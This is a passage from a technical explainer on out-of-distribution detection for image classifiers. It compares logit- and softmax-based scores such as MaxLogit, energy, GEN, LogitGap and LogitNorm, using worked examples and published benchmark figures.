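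The StreetHazards network has only 12 classes, so a large number of similar classes can't explain MaxLogit's advantage. Hendrycks and colleagues point to the boundaries between objects, where both scores produce many false alarms but MaxLogit produces fewer. They suggest this is because the prediction shifts from one class to another there. Suppose a pixel in the middle of the road has a "road" logit of 8 and all other logits are 0. If the "sidewalk" logit has also risen to 8 at the kerb, MSP drops from nearly 1 to 0.50, while MaxLogit stays at 8.

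The hand-off keeps MaxLogit from dropping only if the second logit rises before the first one falls. If they cross halfway, at 4 each, MaxLogit drops by half as well. The paper offers the hand-off as a possible explanation but doesn't test it.

Basart suggests another cause, which is that MaxLogit's wider range of values keeps boundaries sharper when the network's output is interpolated to match the image's higher resolution. But a wider range can't be enough on its own, because multiplying every score by ten would widen the range without changing how the pixels rank, before or after interpolation.

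### Standardising the largest logit for each class

MaxLogit applies one threshold to all classes, even though the same logit can mean different things for different classes. In *Standardized Max Logits*, Jung, Lee and colleagues (2021) found that unexpected objects labelled "road" could have higher logits than genuine trains in their street-scene network.

Their correction uses the mean μ_c and standard deviation σ_c of the largest logit over all training pixels that the network assigns to class c. A new pixel with predicted class c gets the score

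S = (z_max − μ_c) / σ_c

Suppose the largest logit has a mean of 12 and a standard deviation of 2 for pixels labelled "road", and a mean of 6 and a standard deviation of 1 for pixels labelled "train". If the network labels a dog "road" with a logit of 8, the dog ranks as more familiar than an ordinary train pixel with a logit of 6. Subtracting each class's mean and dividing by its standard deviation gives the dog a score of −2 and the train a score of 0, so the dog now ranks as less familiar.

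Jung and colleagues tested this on the validation images of Fishyscapes Lost & Found, a set of real road photographs with unexpected obstacles. Standardisation alone raised AUROC from 92.0% to 96.5% and cut FPR95 from 38.1% to 15.5%. The standardised score still uses only the largest logit and the predicted class, so none of this gain comes from the logits of the other classes.

Their full method also smooths the scores, first replacing those of boundary pixels with averages of their neighbours' scores and then blurring the result. This lowered FPR95 only slightly further, to 14.5%, and applying the same steps to raw MaxLogit scores raised their FPR95 by 2.6 points. Jung and colleagues suggest that averaging raw logits fails because the same value means different things for different classes.

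The improvement also matters for ordinary driving scenes, because false alarms spoil the normal segmentation. Mean intersection over union is a standard measure of how well the predicted regions match the true ones. At a threshold that catches 95% of the unexpected pixels, it fell from 80% to 19% with MSP, to 26% with MaxLogit, and to 69% with the full method.

Jung and colleagues don't say why the classes have different ranges. The formula z_k = w_k · h + b_k allows several causes. One class may have a longer weight vector or a larger bias than another, or its images may produce longer feature vectors. Class frequency could also matter, since roads fill far more of a street scene than trains do. But it can't be the only cause, because the ranges also differ on CIFAR-10, where every class has the same number of images.

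### A separate threshold for each class

Guarrera, Jin and colleagues (2021), in *Class-wise Thresholding for Robust Out-of-Distribution Detection*, demonstrated the CIFAR-10 differences and measured how much the pass rate under a single threshold varies by class. They set the threshold so that 95% of familiar images pass overall. For a DenseNet trained on ImageNet, the share that passed ranged from 72.9% to 100% depending on the predicted class. If the class with the lowest pass rate becomes more common after deployment, the overall false-alarm rate rises, even if the classifier and the appearance of the images stay the same.

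To remedy this, they choose a separate threshold for each predicted class, so that about 95% of its familiar images pass. This narrowed the range on ImageNet to 90.0–94.9%. They acknowledge that it is hard to set a reliable threshold for a class with very few examples.

Evening out the false alarms raised the share of unfamiliar images that MaxLogit missed from 57% to 65% on ImageNet and from 39% to 42% for a CIFAR-10 network, but lowered it from 73% to 71% for a CIFAR-100 network. Guarrera and colleagues consider the trade-off worthwhile.

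Class-specific thresholds made detection worse on ImageNet, even though standardisation, which also amounts to a different cutoff for each class, helped a lot on roads. The effect probably depends on which labels the unfamiliar inputs receive. An obstacle on the road tends to be labelled "road", a class with high logits, so a stricter cutoff for that class catches it. If unfamiliar images mostly receive labels with low typical logits, the cutoffs for those classes have to be lenient, and more unfamiliar images pass.

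In the same experiment, giving lower thresholds to classes with look-alikes made MSP worse on ImageNet, raising the share of unfamiliar images it missed from 64% to 70%. This suggests that the low probabilities of those classes are not MSP's only problem. A threshold low enough to accept ambiguous huskies also accepts unfamiliar images labelled "husky" with the same top probability. KL matching did improve on MSP for ImageNet, perhaps because it uses information about which classes usually share the probability, as well as how confident the classifier usually is. But the two results come from different papers, which used different networks and different unfamiliar images.

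## Scores that use the other logits too

MaxLogit uses only the largest logit. Several scores use the others too, but they differ in whether a high second-largest logit makes an image count as more or less familiar. For an image classified as a hammerhead, a high "great white" logit suggests familiarity if photographs of hammerheads normally raise the logits of other sharks, but unfamiliarity if unfamiliar objects tend to look a little like many classes.

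### The energy score

Liu and colleagues define the energy score with a temperature T,

S(x) = T log Σ_j exp(z_j / T)

and recommend T = 1. Raising any logit raises S, so every runner-up counts in the image's favour. The identity linking the three basic scores makes this plainer, because it can be rearranged as S = MaxLogit − log MSP. Of two images with the same MaxLogit, the energy score prefers the one with the lower softmax confidence. That is sensible for a husky that also looks like a malamute. But unfamiliar images usually have a lower MSP than familiar ones, so the extra term tends to help the wrong images.

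The extra term in the energy score is usually small. In *Anti-Coherence Regularized Absolute Scaling for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Kim, Yoon and Jin (2026) found that, for a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet, the largest logit contributed an average of 97.6% of the energy score on familiar images and 92.3% on unfamiliar ones. Energy and MaxLogit therefore often give similar results, but on ConvNeXt-B, a convolutional network, MaxLogit had an AUROC of 73.8% and energy only 57.6%.

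The energy score became known in 2020 for beating MSP on average across six sets of unfamiliar images. With the threshold set to accept 95% of familiar images, a CIFAR-10 classifier accepted 33.0% of unfamiliar ones using energy, compared with 51.0% using MSP. AUROC rose only from 90.9% to 91.9%, and energy had the lower AUROC on textures and house numbers. For a CIFAR-100 classifier, AUROC rose from 75.5% to 79.6%. The main comparison leaves out MaxLogit, so it can't show whether the other logits contributed to the improvement.

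Two later checks suggest that the other logits often don't improve detection. *GEN* (Liu, Lochman and Zach, 2023), which proposes a rival score, computed the energy from only the M largest logits and varied M from 1, which is MaxLogit, to all 1,000. Detection got worse as M grew on most of the six ImageNet classifiers tested, with a vision transformer (ViT) as the exception.

The energy score also depends on the temperature, T. As T approaches 0, the score approaches MaxLogit. At very high T, it is roughly T log K plus the average logit, so it depends less on any one class. Liu and colleagues raised T from 1 to 1,000 and found that the scores separated familiar from unfamiliar images less well.

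### Does energy measure how common an input is?

Liu and colleagues also make a theoretical claim, that the energy score is aligned with the probability density of the inputs. An energy-based model assigns every input a number and converts these numbers into a density:

p(x) = exp(S(x)) / Z

Here Z is the total of exp(S) over all possible inputs, which makes the density integrate to 1. Since Z is the same for every image, ranking images by S would give the same order as ranking them by density. An unfamiliar image would get a low score because images like it are rare.

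This requires a classifier whose S follows the density, and the paper argues that ordinary training produces one. The cross-entropy loss for an image of class t is S(x) − z_t, and minimising it raises the correct logit and lowers the others. The correct logit dominates S on a familiar image, so training should raise S on familiar images overall.

Adding the same number g(x) to all the logits of an image leaves the probabilities and the loss unchanged, but it multiplies the supposed density by exp(g(x)) before renormalisation. For example, the logits (6, 5, 5) and (1, 0, 0) give the same softmax probabilities, but their energy scores are 6.55 and 1.55, which would make the first image about 148 times as likely as the second. The cross-entropy loss is the same for both sets of logits because it depends only on the predicted probability of each class given the image, not on p(x).

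Something other than the loss has to settle the common offset. In a network trained by gradient descent with enough weight decay, the logits add up to zero, and then

S(x) = −(1/K) Σ_j log p_j

The energy score is now a function of the softmax probabilities alone. It measures how firmly the classifier has ruled out the classes on average, and the derivation doesn't connect this to how often such images occur. Familiar images may well score higher anyway, because training raises their winning logits relative to the rest. But the density formula doesn't guarantee this, so it has to be tested for each network.

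Even a correct density might not be enough to identify unfamiliar inputs. Liu and colleagues cite work showing that generative models, which are trained to estimate density, can give unfamiliar images a high likelihood.

The same paper also trains the level of the energy directly, by fine-tuning the classifier with an extra loss that penalises familiar images for scoring too low and a large collection of outlier photographs for scoring too high. Adding a constant to all the logits changes this loss, so training now constrains their offset. After fine-tuning, the share of unfamiliar images that the CIFAR-10 classifier accepted fell to 3.3%. Most of that improvement probably came from the outlier photographs, since an older method that trains on the same photographs using only softmax probabilities lowered it to 8.5%.

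### LogitGap

Liang, Hou and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Logit Distributions for Reliable Out-of-Distribution Detection*, take the opposite view of the smaller logits. They sorted each image's logits by size and found that the largest was higher for familiar images than for unfamiliar ones, while the rest were lower. In a ResNet-50 trained on CIFAR-10, the largest logit averaged 9.02 for CIFAR-10 images and the other nine averaged −0.12. For unfamiliar images of house numbers, the averages were 5.51 and 0.84.

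Their score, LogitGap, is the largest logit minus the average of the others. With the logits sorted so that z_(1) is the largest,

LogitGap = z_(1) − (1/(N − 1)) Σ_{j=2..N} z_(j)

where N is the number of logits the score uses. In the CIFAR-10 example with all ten logits, the average gap is 9.14 for familiar images and 4.67 for house numbers.

A program can compute LogitGap from the softmax probabilities alone, apart from rounding error, although Liang and colleagues present it as a way to keep information that softmax destroys. An offset common to all the logits cancels when one logit is subtracted from another, so every difference between logits equals the difference between their log-probabilities. LogitGap is therefore also the logarithm of the top probability minus the average logarithm of the others. With N = K, it ranks images almost exactly as Begon and Geurts's high-temperature softmax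 score does.

To show what softmax hides, the paper compares the logits (0.560, −0.981, −0.981) and (0.978, −0.631, −0.498), which both have a top probability of 0.70. LogitGap barely separates them either, since their gaps are 1.540 and 1.543. MaxLogit does separate them, because they differ mainly in offset.

Dropping the offset may even help. The CIFAR-10 figures above give an average over all ten logits of 0.79 for familiar images and 1.31 for house numbers. MaxLogit includes this offset, which in this ResNet-50 raises the scores of the unfamiliar images slightly more. Aigrain and Detyniecki found the reverse on their digit classifier, where familiar images had the higher average.

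According to a theorem, LogitGap accepts no more unfamiliar images than the softmax score does once the softmax temperature exceeds 2(K − 1). The proof establishes this only for higher temperatures, above 2(K − 1) multiplied by a factor that is always greater than 1. At temperatures that high, the softmax score and the full LogitGap rank images almost identically anyway.

The choice of N matters because the lowest logits overlap heavily between familiar and unfamiliar images. One version fixes N at 20% of the classes. Another makes artificial unfamiliar images by blending the features of up to 100 familiar ones and adding noise. It then picks the N that best separates the runner-up logits of the two groups. In tests with 100 classes, any N from 20% to 50% of the classes worked well.

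The table gives AUROCs for the fixed version, averaged over the unfamiliar sets in each row. CLIP matches images to text, so its logits measure how well an image fits each class name.

| Classifier and familiar classes | MSP | MaxLogit | Energy | LogitGap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP, all of ImageNet | 77.2% | 77.0% | 74.8% | 79.2% |
| CLIP, 100 ImageNet classes | 90.4% | 90.1% | 89.1% | 91.4% |
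| CLIP, 20 ImageNet classes | 97.2% | 97.3% | 96.7% | 98.1% |
| ResNet-50, CIFAR-10 | 89.8% | 89.9% | 90.0% | 90.6% |

The third row is the most relevant to class similarity because its 20 known classes were picked for their resemblance to the ten unfamiliar ones, as a wolf resembles a dog. LogitGap cut the share of unfamiliar images that passed from 22.6% with MSP to 14.0%.

The gains are consistent but small, about 1 or 2 points of AUROC. For CIFAR-10, the 20% rule would make N equal to 2, so the score would be the gap between the two largest logits. If the last row uses that score, it provides no evidence about the other eight logits.

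### The useful logits differ between networks

Shijo, Yoshihama and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection with Adaptive Top-K Logits Integration*, tested which of an ImageNet classifier's 1,000 sorted logits help detect unfamiliar images. They used each rank alone as a detector, with plant and animal photographs from the iNaturalist collection as the unfamiliar images. In all eight networks they examined, at least one lower-ranked logit did at least as well as the largest, but the useful ranks differed between networks. In Eva, a vision transformer, the 190th and 900th logits separated familiar from unfamiliar images about as well as the largest did, while the values of the 2nd and 350th overlapped heavily between the two groups. In ResNet-50d, the 350th was also useful.

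They then compared the three basic scores. MSP in effect subtracts the other logits from the largest one, MaxLogit ignores them, and energy adds them. The table shows each score's FPR95, averaged over six unfamiliar datasets, where lower is better.

| Network | MSP (subtracts) | MaxLogit (ignores) | Energy (adds) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50d | 77.8% | 80.3% | 86.1% |
| MobileNetV3 | 75.0% | 66.4% | 64.3% |
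| Swin Transformer | 54.2% | 47.9% | 48.7% |

A different score performs best on each network. The Swin result is the least certain because MSP and MaxLogit have nearly the same AUROC there (83.7% and 83.6%).

Their method, ATLI, lets the network decide. It standardises each ranked logit using its mean and standard deviation over training images, giving z′_(i), and computes

ATLI = z′_(1) + (1/|M|) Σ_{i∈M} s_i z′_(i)

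M is a set of useful ranks (100 in the main test), and each sign s_i is +1 or −1. ATLI chooses both by comparing training images with artificial unfamiliar inputs. Half of these inputs are equal blends of two photographs from different classes, and the rest are feature vectors drawn from the fringes of the training distribution. A rank gets a plus sign if its average logit is at least as high on the training images as on the artificial inputs.

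ATLI averaged an AUROC of 86.9% over six networks, compared with 82.1% for MSP, 81.9% for MaxLogit and 80.7% for energy. When Shijo and colleagues used all the ranks and gave them all the same sign, ResNet-50d did better with minus signs and MobileNetV3 with plus signs, but the chosen signs beat both settings on every network.

Choosing the ranks separately for each network mattered less on average. A fixed range, from the 10th to the 80th logit, reached 86.8%. The two versions differed mainly on Eva, where adapting the ranks raised AUROC from 87.3% to 92.3%. The fixed range was slightly better on some other networks.

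Strong runners-up are evidence that an image is familiar in MobileNetV3, but evidence against it in ResNet-50d. This is hard to reconcile with a general claim that familiar images can be detected because similar classes respond together. If that were the main effect, strong runners-up should favour familiarity in every network. Even where they do, similarity needn't be the reason, since an offset that is higher for familiar images would raise the logits at every rank, whether or not the classes are related.

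Sorting also discards which class each logit belongs to. If "teapot" and "malamute" swapped logits on a picture of a husky, ATLI would give the same score, and so would LogitGap and energy. All three depend on how many other classes have high logits and how high they are. Related classes can affect those numbers, but a plausible set of runners-up gets the same score as an implausible set with the same logits. A logit at rank 900 is also unlikely to reflect resemblance between the input and that class, and probably reflects how widely the whole vector is spread.

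### GEN does it with softmax probabilities

*GEN* reaches similar accuracy without any logits. Its score is a generalised entropy of the M largest probabilities,

GEN = −Σ_{j=1..M} p_j^γ (1 − p_j)^γ

with M = 100 and γ = 0.1 in the ImageNet tests. The small exponent magnifies small probabilities. A probability of one in a billion, which would barely affect ordinary entropy, becomes about 0.13 when raised to the power 0.1.

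Suppose a classifier with 100 classes gives two images the same top probability, 0.9. On the first image the remaining 0.1 goes to a single class, and on the second it is spread evenly over the other 99. MSP scores both images the same. GEN gives the first image −1.6 and the second about −50, which marks the second as far less familiar. Like LogitGap, GEN gives an image a lower score when the runners-up are spread over many classes.

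Here are the AUROCs on six ImageNet classifiers, averaged over four sets of unfamiliar images.

| Network | MSP | MaxLogit | Energy | GEN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BiT | 77.0% | 78.4% | 77.4% | 80.0% |
| DeiT | 79.4% | 76.8% | 72.8% | 84.6% |
| RepVGG | 78.0% | 77.5% | 76.3% | 81.3% |
| ResNet-50-D | 78.0% | 75.5% | 71.3% | 82.8% |
| Swin | 87.6% | 88.4% | 87.8% | 91.5% |
| ViT-B/16 | 89.3% | 94.6% | 94.9% | 94.3% |
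| Average | 81.6% | 81.9% | 80.1% | 85.7% |

GEN beats both logit scores on five of the six networks and comes within 0.6 points of them on the sixth. Ordinary entropy, which also uses only the probabilities, averages 83.1%. Dividing Swin's logits by 2 before softmax raised MSP's AUROC from 87.6% to 88.5%, level with MaxLogit.

GEN's advantage over MSP may be smaller than the table suggests. On two more sets of scene photographs, tested with the same settings of M and γ, GEN averaged 83.9% and MSP 83.1%. MaxLogit averaged 80.7% and energy 78.1%, so GEN still did better than the logit scores.

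Other groups have found similar results. In tests by Shijo and colleagues, GEN averaged 85.3%, 1.5 points below ATLI but more than three points above MaxLogit. This is strong evidence that the logits below the largest one contain information useful for detection, and that softmax preserves it. Results from KL matching supported the same conclusion, but that method needs validation images to build its templates, whereas GEN scores an image using only that image's probabilities.

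### Centring the logits by class

Two preprints from October 2026 modify the logits before computing an energy score. In *TriScore*, Gursoy and Mansard (2026) suspect that some classes tend to have high logits whatever the image shows. They average the logit vector over at most 5,000 familiar images, subtract this average from each new image's logits, and compute the energy from the result. If "dog" averages 3 and "truck" averages −1, a logit of 4 becomes 1 for "dog" and 5 for "truck".

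Unlike the sorted scores, this score depends on which class each logit belongs to. But it uses only one average per class, so it doesn't capture which classes' logits rise together. It also removes only an offset that all images share, so an offset that varies from image to image still affects the score.

TriScore combines this energy with two other signals. The first is the gap between the largest logit and the average of the next four, divided by how fast that gap changes when the features change slightly. The second is how stable the probabilities are when the image is flipped or cropped. TriScore then gives more weight to whichever signal is most unusual for that image.

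TriScore compares best with other methods on images that an attacker has altered to fool the classifier. Over ten kinds of attack, its average AUROC was the highest of 16 methods on all four ImageNet networks, though it ranged only from 62% to 72%. These images still show known classes, so the test is weak evidence of how well TriScore detects new kinds of object. On ordinary unfamiliar images, it averaged 82.7%, about the same as MaxLogit (82.8%) and well below GEN (86.2%).

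The ablations, which test the parts separately, show little benefit from class-centred energy. Gursoy and Mansard conclude that it is best used as part of the combination, not as a replacement for the usual energy score. On a ResNet-50 under attack, the gap-based signal alone did better than all three signals combined.

### Scaling the logits

Scaling methods multiply each image's logits by a factor specific to that image. SCALE, the method Kim and colleagues start from, divides the sum of all the image's features by the sum of the largest ones to get a ratio r, then multiplies the features by exp(r). If biases are ignored, this multiplies every logit by exp(r). The ratio is higher when activity is spread over many features than when a few dominate, and familiar images more often have spread-out activity. A related method, LTS, applies such a factor directly to the logits.

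These methods then compute the energy score from the scaled logits. Multiplying all the logits by a large factor widens the gap between the largest and the rest, so the others barely affect the score. In the ResNet-50 mentioned earlier, the largest logit's share of the energy score rose to at least 99.9% for both familiar and unfamiliar images. The methods are therefore close to a rescaled MaxLogit.

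SCALE works well on networks whose features can't be negative. In others, such as most transformers, positive and negative features cancel in the sums and the ratio loses its meaning. Kim and colleagues fix this by summing absolute values. They then subtract a multiple of what they call anti-coherence, the share of the contributions to the winning logit that push it down:

A = C_n / (C_p + C_n)

C_p is the sum of the positive products of weight and feature, and C_n is the sum of the absolute values of the negative ones. A winning logit of 5 might come from 6 − 1, which has an anti-coherence of 0.14, or from 15 − 10, which has an anti-coherence of 0.40. Unfamiliar images tend to have higher anti-coherence.

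The table shows what each step adds on four of the ten ImageNet networks, as AUROCs averaged over five unfamiliar sets.

| Network | MSP | Energy | SCALE | With absolute values | With anti-coherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 81.2% | 83.7% | 90.2% | 90.2% | 90.7% |
| Swin-B | 79.3% | 64.2% | 63.6% | 77.5% | 83.3% |
| ViT-B/16 | 80.6% | 72.1% | 68.3% | 81.6% | 82.9% |
| ConvNeXt-B | 80.3% | 57.6% | 64.3% | 81.5% | 86.3% |

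On the ResNet-50, nearly all of the improvement comes from SCALE itself. On the other three networks, SCALE and energy do worse than MSP. The absolute values mostly make up that difference, and anti-coherence accounts for most of the gain over MSP. The complete method had the best average AUROC on six of the ten networks and was within about a point of the best on the rest. It also did best on CIFAR-10, but several simpler methods beat it on CIFAR-100.

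This improvement comes from extra information in the feature vector, one layer before the logits, and none of it depends on the logits of other classes. Two images can have identical logit vectors and still differ in anti-coherence, because each logit is a sum and different terms can add up to the same total.

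## Class similarity or feature magnitude

Most logit scores depend heavily on the largest logit, which can be low for two different reasons. If θ_k is the angle between an image's feature vector and the weight vector of class k, then

z_k = ‖w_k‖ ‖h‖ cos θ_k + b_k

The length of the weight vector, ‖w_k‖, and the bias are the same for every image, so a class's logit varies only with the feature norm ‖h‖ and the cosine. The feature norm measures how strongly the features respond overall, and the cosine measures how well their combination matches the class. If unfamiliar images mostly differ from familiar ones in feature norm, MaxLogit's success may have little to do with which classes an image resembles.

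### How length and angle lower the largest logit

In the toy classifier, the features (2, 1) point in the same direction as the "cat" weights. Both vectors have a length of √5, so the "cat" logit is √5 × √5 × cos 0° = 5. Halving the length of the features halves every logit. Turning the features by 60 degrees also halves the "cat" logit, because cos 60° is 0.5, but it brings the other two logits close to the "cat" logit.

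| Features | Length | Cosine with "cat" | Cat | Dog | Truck | MSP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (2, 1) | 2.24 | 1 | 5 | 3 | −1 | 0.88 |
| (1, 0.5) | 1.12 | 1 | 2.5 | 1.5 | −0.5 | 0.71 |
| (0.13, 2.23) | 2.24 | 0.5 | 2.5 | 2.4 | 2.1 | 0.39 |

MaxLogit is 2.5 in both of the last two rows, so it doesn't distinguish a weak response from a poor match. MSP also falls in both rows, so softmax does not cancel the feature norm. Ignoring biases, Pearce and colleagues prove that shortening the feature vector always lowers MSP.

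Feature length can have very little effect on MSP, though, when two classes tie. For example, one image might have logits (8, 8, −16), and another, with features half as long, might have logits (4, 4, −8). MaxLogit is 8 for the first and 4 for the second, but MSP is about 0.50 for both. MSP therefore loses most of the information about length on images that strongly resemble two classes.

### The case for feature magnitude

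Vaze and colleagues recommend MaxLogit because unfamiliar images tend to have shorter feature vectors. They trained a small convolutional network without bias terms on six CIFAR-10 classes and used the other four as unknowns. The average feature norm was about the same for both groups at the start of training, but it then grew much more for the known classes.

Vaze and colleagues base their explanation on the cross-entropy loss. Suppose an image of a cat produces logits of 5 for cat, 3 for dog and −1 for a third class. The loss is 0.13, and doubling the length of the feature vector reduces it to 0.02. If the image actually shows a dog, the same doubling raises the loss from 2.1 to 4.0. Training therefore favours long feature vectors for images that the network classifies correctly and short ones for images that it gets wrong. Vaze and colleagues expect images of new classes to get short vectors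 too, as difficult training images do. This would also explain their finding that more accurate classifiers tend to be better at rejecting unknown classes.

They found that the feature norm alone performed remarkably well as a familiarity score. MaxLogit also beat MSP on this network, which they attribute to softmax cancelling information about magnitude. But MSP depends on the feature norm too, so the comparison doesn't establish that the norm caused the difference. The advantage can also be small, as in their simplest training set-up on Tiny ImageNet, where switching from MSP to MaxLogit raised AUROC from 68.9% to 69.6%.

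### The Familiarity Hypothesis

*The Familiarity Hypothesis* (Dietterich and Guyer, 2022) addresses why the feature vectors are shorter. It proposes that MaxLogit works mainly by detecting the absence of familiar features rather than the presence of new ones. A network trained on cats and trucks learns to detect fur and wheels. An octopus has neither, so few of the features with positive weights activate, and every logit stays low.

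In a network trained on six CIFAR-10 classes, images of those classes had an average of about 10 features with an activation above 1, while images of the other four classes had about 6.

A second experiment tested whether the missing features belonged to the object or its background. Dietterich and Guyer trained a classifier on eight PASCAL VOC classes, adding matching ImageNet photographs, and held out seven other classes. They blurred the main object in each familiar photograph and recorded how every feature changed. A drop in activity meant the feature had been responding to something in the object, and a rise meant it had been signalling that something was absent.

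For each unfamiliar image, the largest logit was compared with that of an average familiar image of the same predicted class, and the difference was divided among four types of feature. In the image with the lowest MaxLogit, features that respond to the object and have positive weights lowered the logit by 6.2. Features that signal an absence and have negative weights lowered it by another 1.1, and the other two types together contributed less than 0.2. Across all 857 unfamiliar images, nearly all the variation in MaxLogit came from the first type.

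A new object could also have lowered the logit by activating features that count against the predicted class. This hardly happened, which is the strongest evidence for the hypothesis. However, the experiment only covers features that affect the logit, so a feature with a weight of zero could respond strongly to a new object without changing the results.

Each feature's weights summed to almost exactly zero across the classes, which Dietterich and Guyer attribute to small initial weights and weight decay. The missing features therefore lower the largest logit relative to the average, and softmax preserves that difference.

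### Three predictions and some expected failures

Dietterich and Guyer also derived three predictions from the hypothesis, the first being that MaxLogit would beat the Mahalanobis method. That method measures the distance from an image's features to the nearest class average, adjusted for how the features vary and correlate. It uses the same adjustment for every class, whereas MaxLogit weights each feature by its relevance to the class. In five tests, MaxLogit's AUROCs ranged from 73% to 88% and the Mahalanobis method's from 45% to 63%. MSP was only 0.5 to 3.3 points behind MaxLogit, so most of MaxLogit's advantage over the Mahalanobis method does not depend on avoiding softmax.

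The poor Mahalanobis results may be due more to that particular distance than to comparing features in general. GHOST also compares an image's features with the average features of a class, but it uses a separate standard deviation for each class and feature. It beat MaxLogit on large ImageNet networks.

The second prediction was that hiding part of a known object would make it look unfamiliar. When Dietterich and Guyer replaced the familiar PASCAL photographs with blurred copies, MaxLogit's AUROC fell from 67% to 54%, meaning it could barely distinguish the familiar objects from new ones.

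Third, they predicted that training on additional classes would improve detection because the network would learn more informative features. They chose ten known and ten unknown classes from CIFAR-100 and added the remaining 80 to the training set. The detector still used only the logits of the ten known classes, but its AUROC rose from 75.7% to 88.6%. This fits the hypothesis, although better features would be expected to help under almost any account of detection.

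Dietterich and Guyer expect two further failures, which they did not test. An attacker could slightly alter an image of a new object to raise one logit and hide the object from the detector. The detector should also miss a new object photographed alongside a familiar one, because the familiar object activates its usual features. For such photographs, they suggest locating the objects first and then scoring each one separately.

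### Missing features change the angle too

The Familiarity Hypothesis does not imply that feature magnitude is the only useful signal. Suppose a class has a weight of 1 on each of four features, and every class has a weight of 0 on a fifth.

| Image | Features | Length | Cosine | Logit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar object | (2, 2, 2, 2, 0) | 4.0 | 1.00 | 8 |
| Two features missing | (2, 2, 0, 0, 0) | 2.8 | 0.71 | 4 |
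| New feature added | (2, 2, 2, 2, 5) | 6.4 | 0.62 | 8 |

Losing two features multiplies both the length and the cosine by 0.71, so each accounts for half of the drop on a logarithmic scale. The third image has every familiar feature plus a strong new one. MaxLogit gives it the same score as the familiar object, and the feature norm alone would make it look more familiar. Only the cosine makes it look unusual, so a score based on direction can respond to something new when MaxLogit does not.

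### The case for direction

Zhang and Xiang (2023), in *Decoupling MaxLogit for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, tested the length and the angle separately. They ignored the biases and treated all weight vectors as equally long, so MaxLogit became the product of the largest cosine (MaxCosine) and the feature norm (MaxNorm). They trained versions of a Wide ResNet on CIFAR-100 and tested them on six other image collections.

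The versions differed in their loss and final layer. Focal loss gives more weight to difficult training images, and center loss pulls the features of each class towards their average. A cosine classifier trains using only the angles between feature vectors and class weight vectors, so the network can't reduce its loss by making feature vectors longer. The table gives average AUROCs.

| Final layer | Loss | MaxLogit | MaxCosine | MaxNorm |
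|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | Cross-entropy | 81.0% | 81.8% | 56.9% |
| Ordinary | Focal | 80.2% | 81.5% | 43.9% |
| Ordinary | Center | 79.0% | 79.0% | 64.9% |
| Cosine | Cross-entropy | 82.5% | 84.1% | 76.4% |
| Cosine | Focal | 83.4% | 90.9% | 69.9% |
| Cosine | Center | 89.6% | 77.4% | 89.9% |

Zhang and Xiang conclude that the cosine is the main reason MaxLogit works and that the norm makes it less effective. The first two rows support this. With focal loss, the norm alone is worse than chance, meaning unfamiliar images more often had the longer feature vectors. With an ordinary final layer and center loss, removing the norm makes no difference. In the last row, the norm does far better than the cosine, so how useful each part is depends on how the network was trained.

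The first row also gives a reason to doubt Zhang and Xiang's initial suggestion that MaxLogit's advantage over MSP comes mainly from the feature norm. MSP scored 76.2% on that network, 5.6 points less than MaxCosine, which doesn't use the norm. With focal loss, MSP reached 82.1% and beat the other three scores.

Their new score adds the norm to a multiple of the cosine instead of multiplying the norm by the cosine. This raised AUROC to 82.3% on the network in the first row. On an ImageNet ResNet-50, the new score reached 87.3%, compared with 86.6% for MaxLogit.

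Training separate networks for the two parts, both with a cosine classifier, helped much more. On ImageNet, the cosine from a network trained with focal loss averaged 91.1%, the norm from one trained with center loss averaged 92.4%, and their sum averaged 93.2%. The norm did better than the cosine on scenes from Places365 (91.8% against 86.8%) but much worse on textures (85.2% against 94.4%), so how well it works also depends on what the unfamiliar images show.

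### Comparing directions with class averages

Zhang and Xiang's simplification leaves out the weight lengths and biases, which can matter. If an unfamiliar image goes to a class with a long weight vector or a high bias, its logit can be high even when the match is poor. Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2023), in *A Cosine Similarity-based Method for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, removed the biases and all differences in length from networks that had already been trained. They also tried replacing each weight vector with the average feature vector of its class. Their AUROCs were:

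| Network and training data | Unmodified | Cosine with weights | Cosine with class averages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wide ResNet, CIFAR-10 | 91.3% | 92.5% | 92.5% |
| Wide ResNet, CIFAR-100 | 77.4% | 79.8% | 87.0% |
| DenseNet, CIFAR-10 | 94.6% | 94.4% | 96.4% |
| DenseNet, CIFAR-100 | 80.3% | 75.0% | 89.1% |

Discarding the lengths and biases helped slightly on the Wide ResNet but lowered performance by more than 5 points on the DenseNet trained on CIFAR-100. At least one of the discarded quantities was evidently useful there, but the experiment can't separate the effect of the feature norm from the effects of the other two.

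The larger gains in the last column come from comparing with a different direction, not from removing the norm. This may be because weight vectors only need to tell the classes apart. If every known class activates a feature equally, the weights for that feature may be close to zero, so it has little effect on the logits. The class averages still include that feature, so an image that lacks it will match them less well. *Out-of-Distribution Detection with Relative Angles* (2024) also discards overall scale, but measures angles from the average of all familiar features instead of from zero.

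### Training with a fixed logit length

Wei, Xie and colleagues (2022), in *Mitigating Neural Network Overconfidence with Logit Normalization*, see growing magnitudes as a problem. They measured the length of the logit vector, which differs from the feature norm but grows with it if the direction stays the same. In a CIFAR-10 network, the average length kept growing during training, both for CIFAR-10 images and for unfamiliar images of house numbers. Longer logit vectors raise softmax confidence without changing the prediction, so the network ended up making very confident predictions for both groups.

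Their method, LogitNorm, divides the logit vector by its length and by a temperature τ before computing the training loss:

loss = −log [ exp(z_t / (τ‖z‖)) / Σ_j exp(z_j / (τ‖z‖)) ]

Here t is the correct class. The normalised vector always has length 1/τ, so the network can lower the loss only by changing the vector's direction. The temperature τ has to be small, because with ten classes and τ = 1 the logits can't differ enough for confident predictions, and the loss can't fall below about 0.80. The CIFAR-10 experiments used τ = 0.04, which gives a length of 25.

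With MSP as the detector, LogitNorm raised the average AUROC from 91.6% to 96.9% on CIFAR-10 and from 75.1% to 85.7% on CIFAR-100. At a threshold that accepts 95% of familiar images, the share of unfamiliar images accepted fell from 49.5% to 15.7% on CIFAR-10 and from 79.8% to 58.5% on CIFAR-100. These improvements are much larger than those most logit scores achieve on an ordinary network, and the detector still uses only the largest softmax probability.

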